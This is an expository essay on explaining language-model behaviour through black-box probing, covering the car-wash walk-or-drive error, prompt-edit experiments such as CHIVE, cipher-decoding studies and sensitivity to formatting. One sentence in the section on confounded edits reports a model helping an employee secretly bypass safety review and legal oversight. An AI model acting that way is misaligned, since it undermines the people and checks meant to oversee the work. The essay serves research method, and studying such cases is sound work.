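# Explaining language model behaviour through public experiments

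## What public probing is, and what would count as an explanation

A language model is a program, trained on a large body of text, that produces text in reply to text. Almost none of the millions of people who use one through a chatbot every day can see the calculations behind its replies. Public probing means experimenting on a model without that access. People outside the company that made the model, including academics and ordinary users, send it prompts, record the outputs, and publish both so that others can run the same test. They can establish how a model behaves, but it is less clear whether they can also establish why. That depends a good deal on what counts as an explanation.

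A question that spread across social media in February 2026 makes a good test case. A user who wants to wash a car asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The car has to be at the car wash, so the answer is to drive. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, recount that all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, and that only five of the 53 models in a follow-up by Opper AI answered correctly across repeated trials. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, found that the weakness extends to other situations. They gave 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, 1,145 questions that each combined an impossible plan with distracting numbers. The best model spotted the problem and declined to go along with the plan only 54.8% of the time. However, they kept questions that a strong model had already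 failed, so the figure describes hard cases and is little evidence of how models perform in everyday use.

Anyone who sees such an answer will ask: why did it do that?

### What an outsider can see and change

A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It takes in the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software around the model picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. Usually the software samples, meaning it picks at random, weighted by the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens get picked. The software can also pick the most probable token every time ("greedy" decoding), which removes the randomness.

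A screenshot of a chatbot's answer therefore shows only one sample of its behaviour. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, ran the car-wash question, with a distance of 100 metres, on the small model Qwen3-8B. Greedy decoding produced "walk" in all ten set-ups. With sampling, the rate of "walk" ranged from 85% to 100% across set-ups. Over all 210 runs, the model chose walking 194 times, driving 10 times and neither 6 times. At a rate of 85%, about one person in seven who tries the question once will not see the error, and may well post that it does not exist. Resampling addresses this problem by running the same prompt many times and reporting how often the behaviour occurs.

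Outsiders often cannot see the whole input either. The company or developer that runs a chatbot usually places its own text, the system prompt, before the user's message, and this text can change the answer completely. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) varied the system prompt for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 20 runs per version. With no system prompt, the model never gave the right answer. The rate of correct answers was 30% with details about the user's car and where it was parked, 85% with an instruction to work through Situation, Task, Action and Result (STAR), and 100% with everything combined. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up on the next version of the model, found that the STAR instruction alone gave 100 correct answers out of 100, but only between 0% and 30% when it was placed inside a long prompt like those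 used in commercial products. Two people who test the same model through different apps may therefore be running quite different experiments.

Someone who can only send inputs and read outputs has black-box access. Some services also return token probabilities, which still count as output and save a lot of resampling. White-box access means being able to read or change the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) and its activations (the numbers the model computes while it processes a particular text). This lets an experimenter intervene inside a run. In a simple case from *PatchLens* (2026), a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter copies an activation from the Paris run into the Rome run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that activation carried information that distinguishes the two answers.

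The kind of access the public has depends on the model. Qwen3-8B is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights, and Jo ran it on an Apple computer. Outsiders have only black-box access to the leading commercial chatbots. Neither kind of access reveals what the developer trained the model on or which outputs the training rewarded.

### Where the idea came from

The idea of studying machines by their behaviour predates the current chatbots. In 2019 Rahwan and colleagues set out a programme called "machine behaviour", which borrowed from ethology, the study of animal behaviour. Language models then made richer experiments possible, because experimenters can question them in plain English.

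In 2022 Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, argued for black-box investigation of language models, which means working out how a model functions by watching what it does. People often compare research on a model's internals to neuroscience, and Shlegeris wanted a counterpart to empirical psychology. He thought the work would suit analytically strong people who love thinking about language but don't especially love mathematics or computer science.

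Thilo Hagendorff, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, posted a preprint on "machine psychology" in 2023. "Psychology is well equipped to investigate black boxes," he says in *How Does ChatGPT Think?* (Scientific American, May 2024). *Machine Psychology* (Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) sets out the proposal more fully and gives practical reasons for studying behaviour: it is what users encounter, the methods still work on very large models, and academics can apply them to commercial models whose internals are secret. It also warns against generalising from a model's answers to, say, a personality questionnaire, because they may describe the model only under one system prompt.

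The most useful ideas borrowed from psychology are probably two cautions about inference. A behaviour may have some cause other than the ability the experimenter had in mind, so the experiment needs a control that separates the two. The ability may also be present when the behaviour doesn't appear, as when someone who can do arithmetic gets an easy sum wrong. Psychologists call this the distinction between performance and competence.

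The car-wash error raises this issue. Wu and colleagues think a model that answers "walk" still has the knowledge that a car must be present to be washed. When they asked models about the relevant facts again without the misleading task, the models could often supply them. But they re-examined only cases in which the first answer had mentioned the problem and still recommended walking, so it is unsurprising that the model could state the fact when asked. The result tells us less about answers that never mention the car.

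In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, Holtzman and Tan (2025) distinguish prompt engineering from prompt science, which helps to sort what people post online. They define prompt engineering as the search for the prompt that works best for a given model, task and dataset, without trying to understand why it works. Prompt science uses a model's inputs to discover and confirm regularities in its outputs, and must make claims that an experiment could prove false. They divide prompt science into exploratory prompting, which means trying new prompts to see what turns up, and prompting studies, which vary the prompt in a structured way to test a hypothesis.

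On these definitions, the original car-wash post was exploratory prompting. A user who rewords the question until the chatbot answers "drive" is doing prompt engineering. A claim such as "the stated distance tips the answer towards walking" belongs to prompt science, because anyone can test it by changing the distance. Holtzman and Tan also make a larger claim, still in dispute, that prompting has so far revealed more about language models than studying their internals has.

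### Three answers to "why"

People who disagree about whether a behaviour has been explained often want different kinds of explanation. They may want to know what in the input caused it, what computation inside the model produced it, or how training led the model to behave this way. For the car-wash question, for example, there is much more evidence about some of these than others.

The evidence about the input is the strongest. Li and colleagues worked with seven open-weight models, for which they could compute exact probabilities without any sampling. For each distance d they calculated a score:

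s(d) = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score means that the model favours walking. They computed it at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, for the car wash and also for a trip to a coffee shop, where nothing needs to come along. If the need to bring the car settled the matter, the car-wash score would stay below zero at every distance. What they found instead was, roughly,

s_carwash(d) ≈ s_coffee(d) + δ

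where δ is a negative number that hardly changes with distance. Depending on the model, its average lay between −2.0 and −10.1. Even the smallest of these shifts cuts the odds of "walk" to about a seventh, so the need for the car does count in every model. It just counts as one consideration among others, and at short range the preference for walking outweighs it. In the six models that failed, the score crossed over to "drive" only at some point between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. So there is a decent answer to "what in the input caused this?", at least for these models: the distance was short.

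Much less is known about the internal computation. Jo's study of Qwen3-8B used an activation oracle, a second language model trained to answer plain-language questions about the activations of the first. Just before the answer appeared in the text, the oracle reported "walk" in 15 of 22 runs (68%), compared with 17% of the time on unrelated texts. That suggests the model was leaning towards walking before it wrote a recommendation. However, the sample is small, and the oracle's accuracy depended heavily on how the question was worded. On stretches of text that contained the answer, it recovered the answer in 11 of 16 cases when Jo asked whether the model was going to say walk or drive, but in only 2 of 16 when Jo asked what answer the model would give. Detecting a leaning also doesn't explain how the model arrived at it. A full explanation would identify the components that turn "100 metres"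 into "walk" and show that altering them alters the output.

We can only guess how training produced the habit. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the general difficulty that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. The training text may contain a lot of advice in favour of walking short distances, and very little that states that a car must be at the car wash, because people already know this. This explanation is plausible, but that is not enough reason to believe it. Testing it would mean searching the training data, or training a model without that advice and asking it the question.

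OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) has the opposite gap. From GPT-5.1 onwards, the company's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The input cause was partly the system prompt for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The training cause was a reward meant to encourage that personality, which scored outputs with creature words higher than comparable outputs without them in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked. Outsiders could have found the link to the personality by switching it on and off and counting mentions of goblins, but they could not have found the reward, because the evidence for it was in OpenAI's training records. The training evidence also helped explain why goblins were spreading in conversations without the Nerdy prompt, which the system prompt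 could not explain. OpenAI offers no account of the computation inside the model, and it removed the reward without one.

An older scheme, from the neuroscientist David Marr, divides explanations slightly differently. In his 1982 book *Vision*, Marr argued that one should understand an information-processing system at several levels. The computational level covers what the system computes and why that suits its task. The algorithmic level covers how it represents the information and the steps it takes from input to output. The implementation level covers what physically carries out those steps. A cash register, for example, computes sums because a shop charges for several items together. It may do so digit by digit with a carry, or in binary, and either procedure can run on gears or on circuits.

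Li and colleagues' curves belong mostly at the computational level, since they describe which outputs go with which inputs. An account of the internal computation covers the algorithmic level and at least part of the implementation level, which are hard to separate in a neural network. Training has no level of its own, because Marr's scheme describes a system as it stands and leaves out its history. But training is relevant to why the system computes this function rather than another. Hagendorff and colleagues mention researchers who try to understand language models through the problem they were trained to solve, much as one might study an animal's habits through its environment.

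Marr's levels are useful here because they help us notice when people, even careful ones, move from claims about one level to claims about another. Li and colleagues state that their claims concern behaviour. Yet they also write that the "computation is of the same kind" in GPT-OSS-120B, the one model of the seven that favoured driving, as in the others. Their evidence is that its curve has a similar shape, but different procedures can produce similar curves. Wu and colleagues write that misleading details "suppress" knowledge, which sounds like a process inside the model, but they observed a difference between answers to two kinds of prompt.

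Behaviour can still provide some evidence about algorithms, however. If a model first checked whether the car has to come along, and answered "drive" whenever it does, its score would stay below zero at every distance and would not change with the cue. None of the seven models behaved that way. Experiments from outside the model can rule out candidate procedures like this one, but it is hard to use them to choose among those that remain.

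### Prediction on new inputs

An outsider can check an explanation of a model's output by measuring its counterfactual simulatability, which is how well the explanation lets an observer infer what the model will output on related inputs. Chen and colleagues proposed this test in their 2023 paper *Do Models Explain Themselves?*. In their example, a model answers "yes" when asked whether eagles can fly, and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would infer that the model also answers "yes" for penguins. If the model answers "no", the explanation has misled the reader about the model, whether or not it is correct about birds.

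Chen and colleagues split the property into precision, the share of new inputs on which the observer's inference matches the model's actual output, and generality, how varied those inputs are. An explanation needs both, because "it answers 'walk' to this exact question" has excellent precision but is useless for predicting answers to other questions. The researchers designed the test for models' explanations of their own answers, but it doesn't depend on who wrote the explanation, so it applies equally to a theory that someone posts online. They also found that precision did not correlate with how plausible people found the explanations.

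This is to be expected, because readers who judge an explanation plausible are mostly judging whether a sensible person might have reasoned that way, and a model's output can have causes that no sensible person would think of. Explanations are also very easy to compose after the result is known, as Jo's two studies show. In February, the STAR template raised Claude Sonnet 4.5 from zero to 85% correct, and Jo's explanation was that the template makes the model state the goal before it reaches a conclusion, which makes the hidden requirement explicit. In July, Jo gave the same instructions to Qwen3-8B. When the system prompt contained only a role for the model and the STAR template, without details about the user, the model recommended walking in all 40 sampled runs. This time the suggested explanation was that a format with an early slot for "Action" commits the model to the wrong answer.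 Both explanations are easy to follow, and each may be true of its own model, but anyone who had relied on the first to predict "drive" in those runs would have been wrong every time.

New inputs can also show that an explanation of a correct answer gives the model too much credit. A model that answers "drive" to the car-wash question may be taking into account that the car has to be there, or it may favour driving as the safe choice. Both explanations predict "drive" for the original question and others of the same kind, so those questions cannot distinguish between them. Li and colleagues suggest asking about a trip to the car wash to buy a gift card, for which the first explanation predicts "walk" and the second still predicts "drive".

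They built 100 such pairs. One version of each includes a requirement, and a small edit removes it from the other. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the action that respects the requirement in essentially every trial where it applied, but also in 18% of trials where it had been removed, compared with about 10% for human raters. The first result alone would look like flawless reasoning. The explanation that the model reasons about the requirement predicts its choices rather well, but it needs amending because it fails in 18% of the edited trials. The explanation that the model always plays safe is clearly worse, because it fails in the other 82%.

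Counterfactual simulatability has several weaknesses as a standard for explanations. A perfect copy of the model would predict its outputs perfectly and explain nothing, so an explanation also has to be short enough for a person to remember and use. The score depends on the observer, who may guess the outputs correctly from common sense alone, so a fair test has to compare guesses made with and without the explanation. The score also depends on who picks the new inputs, since an explanation can hold for a hundred slight variations of a question and fail on the first unusual one.

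It also leaves out two of the three answers to "why". Knowing what a model will do on related questions does not explain how training produced that behaviour. It also doesn't explain what happens inside the model, because different computations can give the same outputs on every input anyone has tried. Six of the runs that Jo examined with the oracle ended in the correct answer, "drive". In five of them, the oracle had reported "walk" shortly before that answer appeared. Six runs are very few, and the oracle may have been wrong about them. But if it was right, those five answers came from a late reversal, and an observer who saw only the final recommendation could not have distinguished them from answers that pointed to driving all along.

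## Testing what causes a behaviour by changing the prompt

A good explanation predicts what a model will do on new inputs. With black-box access, researchers find one by changing part of the prompt and checking whether the behaviour changes too. The change is called a counterfactual prompt edit. For example, Li and colleagues changed a trip to wash the car into a trip to buy a gift card. The result is evidence for or against a behavioural explanation, a claim that some property of the input causes the behaviour.

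The experimenter first records the exact prompt and settings, runs the prompt many times, and defines the behaviour precisely enough that two people would score the same output the same way. The experimenter then lists possible causes, changes one at a time, and runs each new version as many times as the original. Finally, the experimenter predicts the result for a prompt that nobody has run yet, and writes the prediction down before running it.

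### Why a model got a range wrong

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, investigated an error that Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, made when it explained a 50-line animation script. The script contains a function called randomNum, which takes two numbers named max and min, in that order, and returns

`Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min`

Math.random() returns a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. randomNum(10, 2) multiplies that number by 10, rounds down to get a whole number from 0 to 9, and adds 2, so the result is between 2 and 11. Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9.

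The researchers ran the model at temperature 1.0, without a reasoning phase, and cut each response off after 500 tokens. Anyone who wants to repeat a test needs details like these. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in evaluating language models, recommends reporting at least the exact prompt template, the decoding settings, the order of the test items, the number of prompt variants and the rule for combining the results. People who test a chatbot through its app can't supply all of this, because the company usually hides the system prompt, but they can still publish the date, the model's name and the full conversation.

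Of 30 responses to the original prompt, 26 misstated the range. To count these, the researchers needed a question that anyone could answer by reading a single response, so they asked whether the response treats max as the upper limit of the function's output. A response scores "yes" if its range stops at or near max, and "no" if it gives the correct range or none. They fixed the question before making any edits because it is tempting to adjust the definition until the favoured edit seems to work.

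Several things could have caused the error. The arithmetic might be too hard for the model. The order of the two numbers might have led to the mistake, since functions like this usually take the minimum first. Or the model might have relied on the names instead of working through the code. The most informative edit renamed max and min to a and b without changing the arithmetic, the order or anything else in the script. After that change, only 1 response in 30 contained the error.

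Testing other parameter names helped narrow down the cause. The error also appeared with "upper" and "lower", so it doesn't depend on the particular words "max" and "min". "Multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it, but this is weaker evidence than the result for "a" and "b". Besides removing the misleading hint, "multiplier" and "offset" help the model by describing what each number does. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that Gemma gives too much weight to parameter names that suggest a range.

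The scoring question groups correct ranges with missing ones, so 1 error in 30 responses shows that the error nearly vanished, but not that the other 29 gave the correct range. Names like a and b give a model less reason to describe the function in terms of a range, so some responses may not have mentioned one. Repeating the test with separate counts for correct, incorrect and missing ranges would show how often each occurred.

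The explanation also leads to predictions that would be easy to check. If names that suggest a range cause the error, the names "highest" and "lowest" should bring it back in most runs, and "p" and "q" should not. A harder test would use a different function, such as one called "average" that returns a sum. If the model makes a similar mistake there, the explanation should be broadened to misleading names in general. If an experimenter writes down a prediction beforehand, such as "at least 20 errors in 30 runs", the results can show that it was wrong. Otherwise it is easy to find an explanation that fits any result, as Jo's two accounts of the STAR template showed.

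### How much thirty runs can show

An observed rate of 26 in 30, or 87%, is only an estimate of how often the model makes the error on this prompt. Another 30 runs might well produce 24 errors or 28. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the count. For small samples a good choice is the Wilson interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

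Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly when the rate is close to 0 or 1. For 1 error in 30 runs, it gives an interval that starts at −3%.

The Wilson interval is 70% to 95% for the original prompt and 1% to 17% for the version with a and b. These intervals are so far apart that sampling luck is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

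Now suppose someone had run each version once. If the true rates are close to the measured ones, there is an 84% chance that they would have seen the error with max and min and no error with a and b. They would have drawn the right conclusion, but from very little evidence. The interval for the error rate is 21% to 100% after one error in one run, and 0% to 79% after no errors in one run. An edit with no effect, made to a prompt that produces the error half the time, would give the same pair of results one time in four.

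Thirty runs are enough to detect only large effects. If the new names had reduced the errors from 26 to 20, the second interval would have run from 49% to 81%, overlapping with the first, and the change would have been hard to distinguish from chance. For their dataset of test cases, Karvonen and colleagues count an edit as effective if it moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points and as ineffective if it moved it by at most 15. They leave out edits that fall in between.

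The interval also assumes that the experimenter didn't choose the runs for their results. People are more likely to notice a behaviour when it happens to appear unusually often, so the runs where they first noticed it tend to exaggerate its rate. Karvonen and colleagues use the same 30 responses to select a behaviour and to measure its original rate, which probably inflates some of those rates slightly. This hardly matters when the count falls from 26 to 1. But people who start from a surprising screenshot should leave it out of their count and collect fresh runs. Reporting only the most successful of many edits also exaggerates results, and the problem grows when many people experiment at once.

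### Automating the experiments

The randomNum result came from CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a system that Karvonen and colleagues built to carry out this kind of work automatically. It has four steps:

1. **Sample.** The target model answers thousands of prompts, with 30 responses to each. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots.
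2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and rates how unexpected the behaviour is on a scale from 1 to 5. For behaviours that score at least 3 and occur in at least 30% of responses, it writes the yes/no scoring question.
3. **Investigate.** Opus acts as an investigator agent, a language model that runs experiments on another model. It edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways and collects new responses each time. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scores them all with the same question.
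4. **Verify.** A judge model reads the record and rates how well the experiments support the explanation.

An investigation with 30 responses per version of the prompt cost about $1.90 in fees for Opus. A lighter one, with 10 responses per version and fewer edits, cost about $0.90. Neither figure includes the cost of running the target model, which the researchers ran on their own servers. An outsider who studies a commercial model also has to pay for its responses, and testing the original prompt and 15 edits with 30 responses each takes 480 responses.

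The explanations cover a wide range of behaviour. In one hand-picked case, a model asked for a lighthearted comedy wrote a story of psychological decline. The phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted" apparently caused this, since the story stayed a comedy when the investigator changed "hooked on" to "love". In another, a model converting code to MATLAB replaced the user's data with a sine wave. It did the same in other MATLAB prompts the investigator tried, but never with R or JavaScript.

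Karvonen and colleagues warn that many of the written explanations are probably partly wrong or leave out an important cause, however convincing they sound. They therefore rely on the measured effects of the edits rather than treating the explanations as ground truth. In the Gemma case, the measured effect is that renaming two parameters cut the errors from 26 to 1. The claim that Gemma relied on the names instead of tracing the arithmetic is an interpretation of that result. Caution is still needed after the verification step, because Opus 4.6 does both the investigating and the judging, and it may miss the same things in both roles.

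Deciding what to investigate took the most human effort. When the screening model had only a written rubric, it kept selecting uninteresting behaviours, so the researchers had to review its choices by hand many times and add examples. They also found that more capable models produced fewer behaviours with a concrete cause. From the same 4,714 prompts, they got 1,294 usable test cases for Gemma-3-27B but 1,076 for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. The difference is modest and comes from only two models, but the method may find fewer such behaviours in stronger models. The researchers used test cases like these to evaluate tools that read a model's activations, and ran separate investigations to produce data for training models to predict their own behaviour.

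### Predicting failures from how models learn

CHIVE starts with a strange response and looks for its cause. An investigation can also start with a theory of the model and predict where it will fail, as McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) did for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Embers of Autoregression*. Such models learn mostly by predicting the next word of internet text, and the researchers argued that this training should affect performance even on tasks that seem unrelated to it. A model should do better on a task that is common in its training text than on a rare task of the same complexity, and better when the correct answer is a probable piece of text. They expected the probability of the input to matter too, but less.

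It may seem odd that the probability of the answer should matter when a task has only one right answer, as decoding a cipher does. McCoy and colleagues explain it with Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate answer fits the coded message, and the second measures how common that text is in general. If a model knew the cipher perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every wrong answer, so the second could not affect the result. If its knowledge is imperfect, several candidates remain, and more common text has an advantage. The researchers make this argument at what Marr called the computational level, so they don't claim that a model actually calculates these two factors.

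The clearest test used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How" becomes "Ipx". There are 25 possible shifts, and the same method decodes them all. In a large collection of web text, the most common shifts were 1, 3 and 13. Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and people in online forums use 13 to hide spoilers. GPT-4 decoded 82% of ordinary sentences correctly with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and at least half with a shift of 13. It decoded only 2% with a shift of 2, and less than 3% with each of the 22 uncommon shifts.

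Some of the other comparisons for GPT-4 gave similar results:

| Comparison | More common or probable | Less common or probable |
|---|---:|---:|
| Decode a shift of 13 into an ordinary sentence / a jumble of words | 51% | 13% |
| Join the first / second letters of a list of words | 76% | 3% |
| Sort words alphabetically / in reverse | 80% | 32% |
| Sort numbers in descending / ascending order | 80% | 82% |

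Comparing ascending and descending number order is a useful control because the theory predicts little difference between them. Alphabetical order appears in web text about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but descending order appears only about 1.5 times as often as ascending order. If GPT-4 were just worse at sorting in reverse, it should also have done worse at sorting numbers in descending order.

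The theory also predicted which mistakes the models would make. McCoy and colleagues took ordinary sentences, changed one word in each to something unlikely, and encoded them by shifting each letter 13 places. One sentence included the phrase "collaborate with otters", and GPT-4 decoded "otters" as "others". Both models produced the more probable sentence more often than the correct one, which no one could have predicted from knowing only that the models were bad at ciphers.

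Frequency in web text did not predict every result. GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with a shift of 13, even though 13 was by far the most common in the web text. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may contain a different mixture of forum posts and articles about ciphers. This may be true, but they proposed it after seeing the result. They did not have GPT-4's training data, so they had to estimate frequencies from public collections of text. The experiments therefore provide strong evidence that common tasks are easier, but less direct evidence that their frequency in training is the reason. Direct evidence would require training a model on text in which the tasks appear at different frequencies.

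The researchers claimed only that some tasks are harder than others for the models, not that the models can't do them. Anyone could refute the claim that GPT-4 can't decode a shift of 2 by finding a prompt that works. The claim that a shift of 2 is harder than a shift of 3 is more robust, and testing it only requires using the same kind of prompt for both. The result may still depend on the product tested. McCoy and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 was much better at reversing a list of words in the chat interface than through the API, which developers use, although they didn't study this systematically.

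A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers. They had already published their predictions, so they couldn't have fitted them to o1's results. The model did much better than its predecessors, especially on rare tasks, where it often did as well as on common ones. But its decoding accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable.

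The model used more tokens on some tasks than on others, even when its accuracy was almost the same. It formed acronyms from first letters with 100% accuracy and from second letters with 99.9%, but it used far more tokens for the second letters. OpenAI didn't show users the reasoning itself, but it did report the number of tokens, which was enough for this comparison.

Written reasoning can help because it lets a model decode one letter at a time. In an example from *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o correctly decoded a message with a shift of 6 after writing out what each letter becomes, but failed to encode one when it answered straight away. Describing the right method isn't always enough. Asked to decode "udnler coptzh" with a shift of 3, GPT-4o explained the method correctly but answered "ranker zlmqwe" instead of "rakibo zlmqwe". It decoded the second meaningless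 string perfectly but turned the first into an English word, which is the kind of error that McCoy and colleagues' theory predicts. This is only one example, and both GPT-4o and o1-preview are old models, so their scores are a poor guide to how accurately current models decode ciphers. Anyone can run the same comparisons on a current model, with harder ciphers if necessary.

### Edits that change two things

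An edit to a prompt often changes more than the experimenter intended. Adding an instruction also makes the prompt longer, and replacing a rare word with a common one may change the tone. If the behaviour then changes, either difference could be the cause. A judge model flagged roughly a tenth of the CHIVE edits it checked for this problem. Sometimes the investigator had deliberately changed several things at once, and sometimes an edit to a long conversation had introduced accidental changes.

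Deleting a single line from a prompt can show that the line affects a behaviour, but not which words in it are responsible. In one CHIVE investigation, a model helped an employee secretly bypass safety review and legal oversight. The proposed explanation was a line in the system prompt that told the model to be "direct, honest, and bold". Finding out which of the three adjectives is responsible would require removing them one at a time.

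When two properties normally occur together, a good experiment finds cases that separate them. McCoy and colleagues asked models to count the items in a list. Large numbers are rarer in text than small ones, and they also take more work to count to. So they picked numbers that are much more common than their neighbours, and compared accuracy on each with accuracy on the two numbers below and the two above. The average size was the same in both groups, but the models were still much more accurate on the common numbers.

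Their comparison of two formulas needed a similar check. The first, (9/5)x + 32, converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and the second, (7/5)x + 31, has no special use. The formulas give different answers for the same values of x, and the first formula's answers might have been more common numbers. The researchers therefore ran another version that used different inputs for each formula so that the correct answers were the same. GPT-4 scored 44% on the temperature formula and 0% on the other.

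McCoy and colleagues could not always separate the effects of input and output probability. When they asked models to swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it, GPT-4 scored 83% when the correct answer was an ordinary sentence and 2% when it was jumbled words. But the input and output in this task consist of nearly the same words, so a probable output nearly always comes with a probable input. Further experiments suggested that the output's probability caused the difference, though McCoy and colleagues present this conclusion only as likely.

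### Causes that depend on each other

Changing one thing at a time works best when each cause has the same effect whatever the rest of the prompt contains. In the o1 tests, the effect of the shift depended on how probable the answer was. The model decoded the much more common shift of 13 better than a shift of 12 when the answer was a less probable sentence, but about as well when the answer was a highly probable one. An experimenter who used only highly probable sentences would have concluded that the choice of shift no longer mattered.

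The solution is to test the causes in combination. Two shifts and two kinds of sentence make four versions, or 120 runs at 30 runs each. Five features that can each be present or absent make 32 combinations, or 960 runs. In practice, people have to choose which combinations to test, and they need some theory of the behaviour to choose well.

Testing one edit at a time can miss causes when two are each sufficient. Suppose the animation script had also contained a comment with the wrong range. Renaming the parameters might then have made no difference, because the comment would still have misled the model, and deleting only the comment might have made no difference because of the names. Someone who tried each edit separately would have wrongly dismissed both causes, and only making both edits together would have revealed the mistake. An edit that has no effect shows only that the feature wasn't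 necessary in that prompt, not that it never matters.

The effect of an edit can also depend on the model. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a method for generating instructions automatically and tests it on shift ciphers. The method helped most with uncommon shifts, but for a shift of 10 it clearly improved Llama 3.1 405B's accuracy and reduced GPT-4o's. An explanation of behaviour should therefore name the models it was tested on.

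### Sensitivity to formatting

The most serious objection to this approach is that small and apparently meaningless changes to a prompt can alter the result. In 2023 Sclar and colleagues varied details such as spacing, capital letters and the characters between parts of a prompt. According to *EvalSafetyGap*, the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. For GPT-3.5 the largest gap was 56 points, but the median across 53 tasks was only 6.4, so such large gaps are not typical. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a study of 20 models and 39 tasks in which paraphrasing the instructions also changed which models scored highest.

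Newer models have the same problem. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt. They tried 30 characters on MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions. The best and worst characters gave scores 18 points apart for Llama-3.1-8B and 29 points apart for Gemma-2-9B. GPT-4o scored 79% with "@" and 33% with "?". But its average over all 30 characters was 69%, with a standard deviation of about 9 points, so the question mark was an unusually bad choice. The gap between best and worst also depends on how many characters researchers try, since adding more can widen it but not narrow it.

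Some of the measured sensitivity comes from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points, under a conventional method that compares the probabilities of the answer options. The standard deviation fell to half a point when another language model judged whether written answers were correct. This comparison changes both the form of the answer and the way it is scored, but it still shows that a low score doesn't always mean the model answered wrongly.

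*Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) reports similar results from 140,000 responses by four models. The prompts were padded to the same number of characters so that length would not affect the comparison. Sensitivity to the requested output format differed sharply between models, and much of the difference in accuracy was associated with whether the scoring program could extract an answer. The simplest precaution is to read some of the outputs before concluding that a change of format has made a model less capable.

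Stable averages can hide changes on individual questions, however, and people who probe chatbots usually care about individual questions. Hua and colleagues asked human annotators to check answers to 50 questions from each of six tests, under all 12 templates. The verdict was the same for every template on 73% of the questions and varied with the template on the other 27%. The researchers had turned off random sampling, so this wasn't ordinary variation between runs. These changes largely cancel out in the average score, but they matter a great deal to someone who wants to know why a model got a particular question wrong.

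Holtzman and Tan argue that this sensitivity is useful to researchers, even if it annoys users. A model has to infer a lot from a short prompt, including who might have written it and what kind of text should follow. For example, correctly placed commas might go with correct answers to maths problems in the training text, even though people may think a comma is meaningless. An unexpected effect of a comma would then be evidence of what the model learned. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) similarly treats sensitivity to individual words as a statistical pattern to study instead of noise to remove.

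This is a good reply when the sensitivity follows a rule that predicts new cases. Gemma's reaction to parameter names looked like an oddity until the investigator tried several pairs of names and found a pattern. The reply is less convincing for separators. Su and colleagues could put any of the models they compared in first place by choosing the right one, so a separator that helps one model may do little for another. Knowing that a behaviour changed also doesn't explain much when the change follows no known rule, even if there is a reason for it. For example, Karvonen and colleagues mention a story whose main character changed from Sarah to Anna after trivial edits. They excluded such cases from their tests because they didn't expect anyone to be able to predict them from a model property that people can currently describe.

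The objection also applies to the edits themselves. If almost any change can affect the output, an edit meant to remove a cause may have worked only because it disturbed the prompt. Running the same edited prompt again cannot rule this out. A better check is to make the same change in several wordings and add a few edits that should have no effect. Karvonen and colleagues did something similar. They described each edit by its purpose, such as changing an athlete to a musician, and had an agent make the edit again from that description on the target model. About 90% of the results held up. They had already removed cases with only vague explanations, so the failure rate would probably be higher without this filter.

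## Asking the model why, and reading its written reasoning

People who get a strange answer from a chatbot usually ask it why before they try editing the prompt, and it almost always produces a reason. That reason is also generated text, and generating it doesn't require any check of what caused the first answer.

The reason a model gives may still be right. While writing it, the model can use numbers it computed for earlier parts of the conversation, and some of these may carry information about the cause. But it has had little training in using that information. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) points out that models first learn about the outside world, and that the usual later training never rewards them for predicting what they would do in a separate conversation. The training text also contains many reasons that people give for their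 own actions, so a model can produce a plausible one without knowing anything about itself. That may be why Claude describes the school method of addition when its internal computation works differently.

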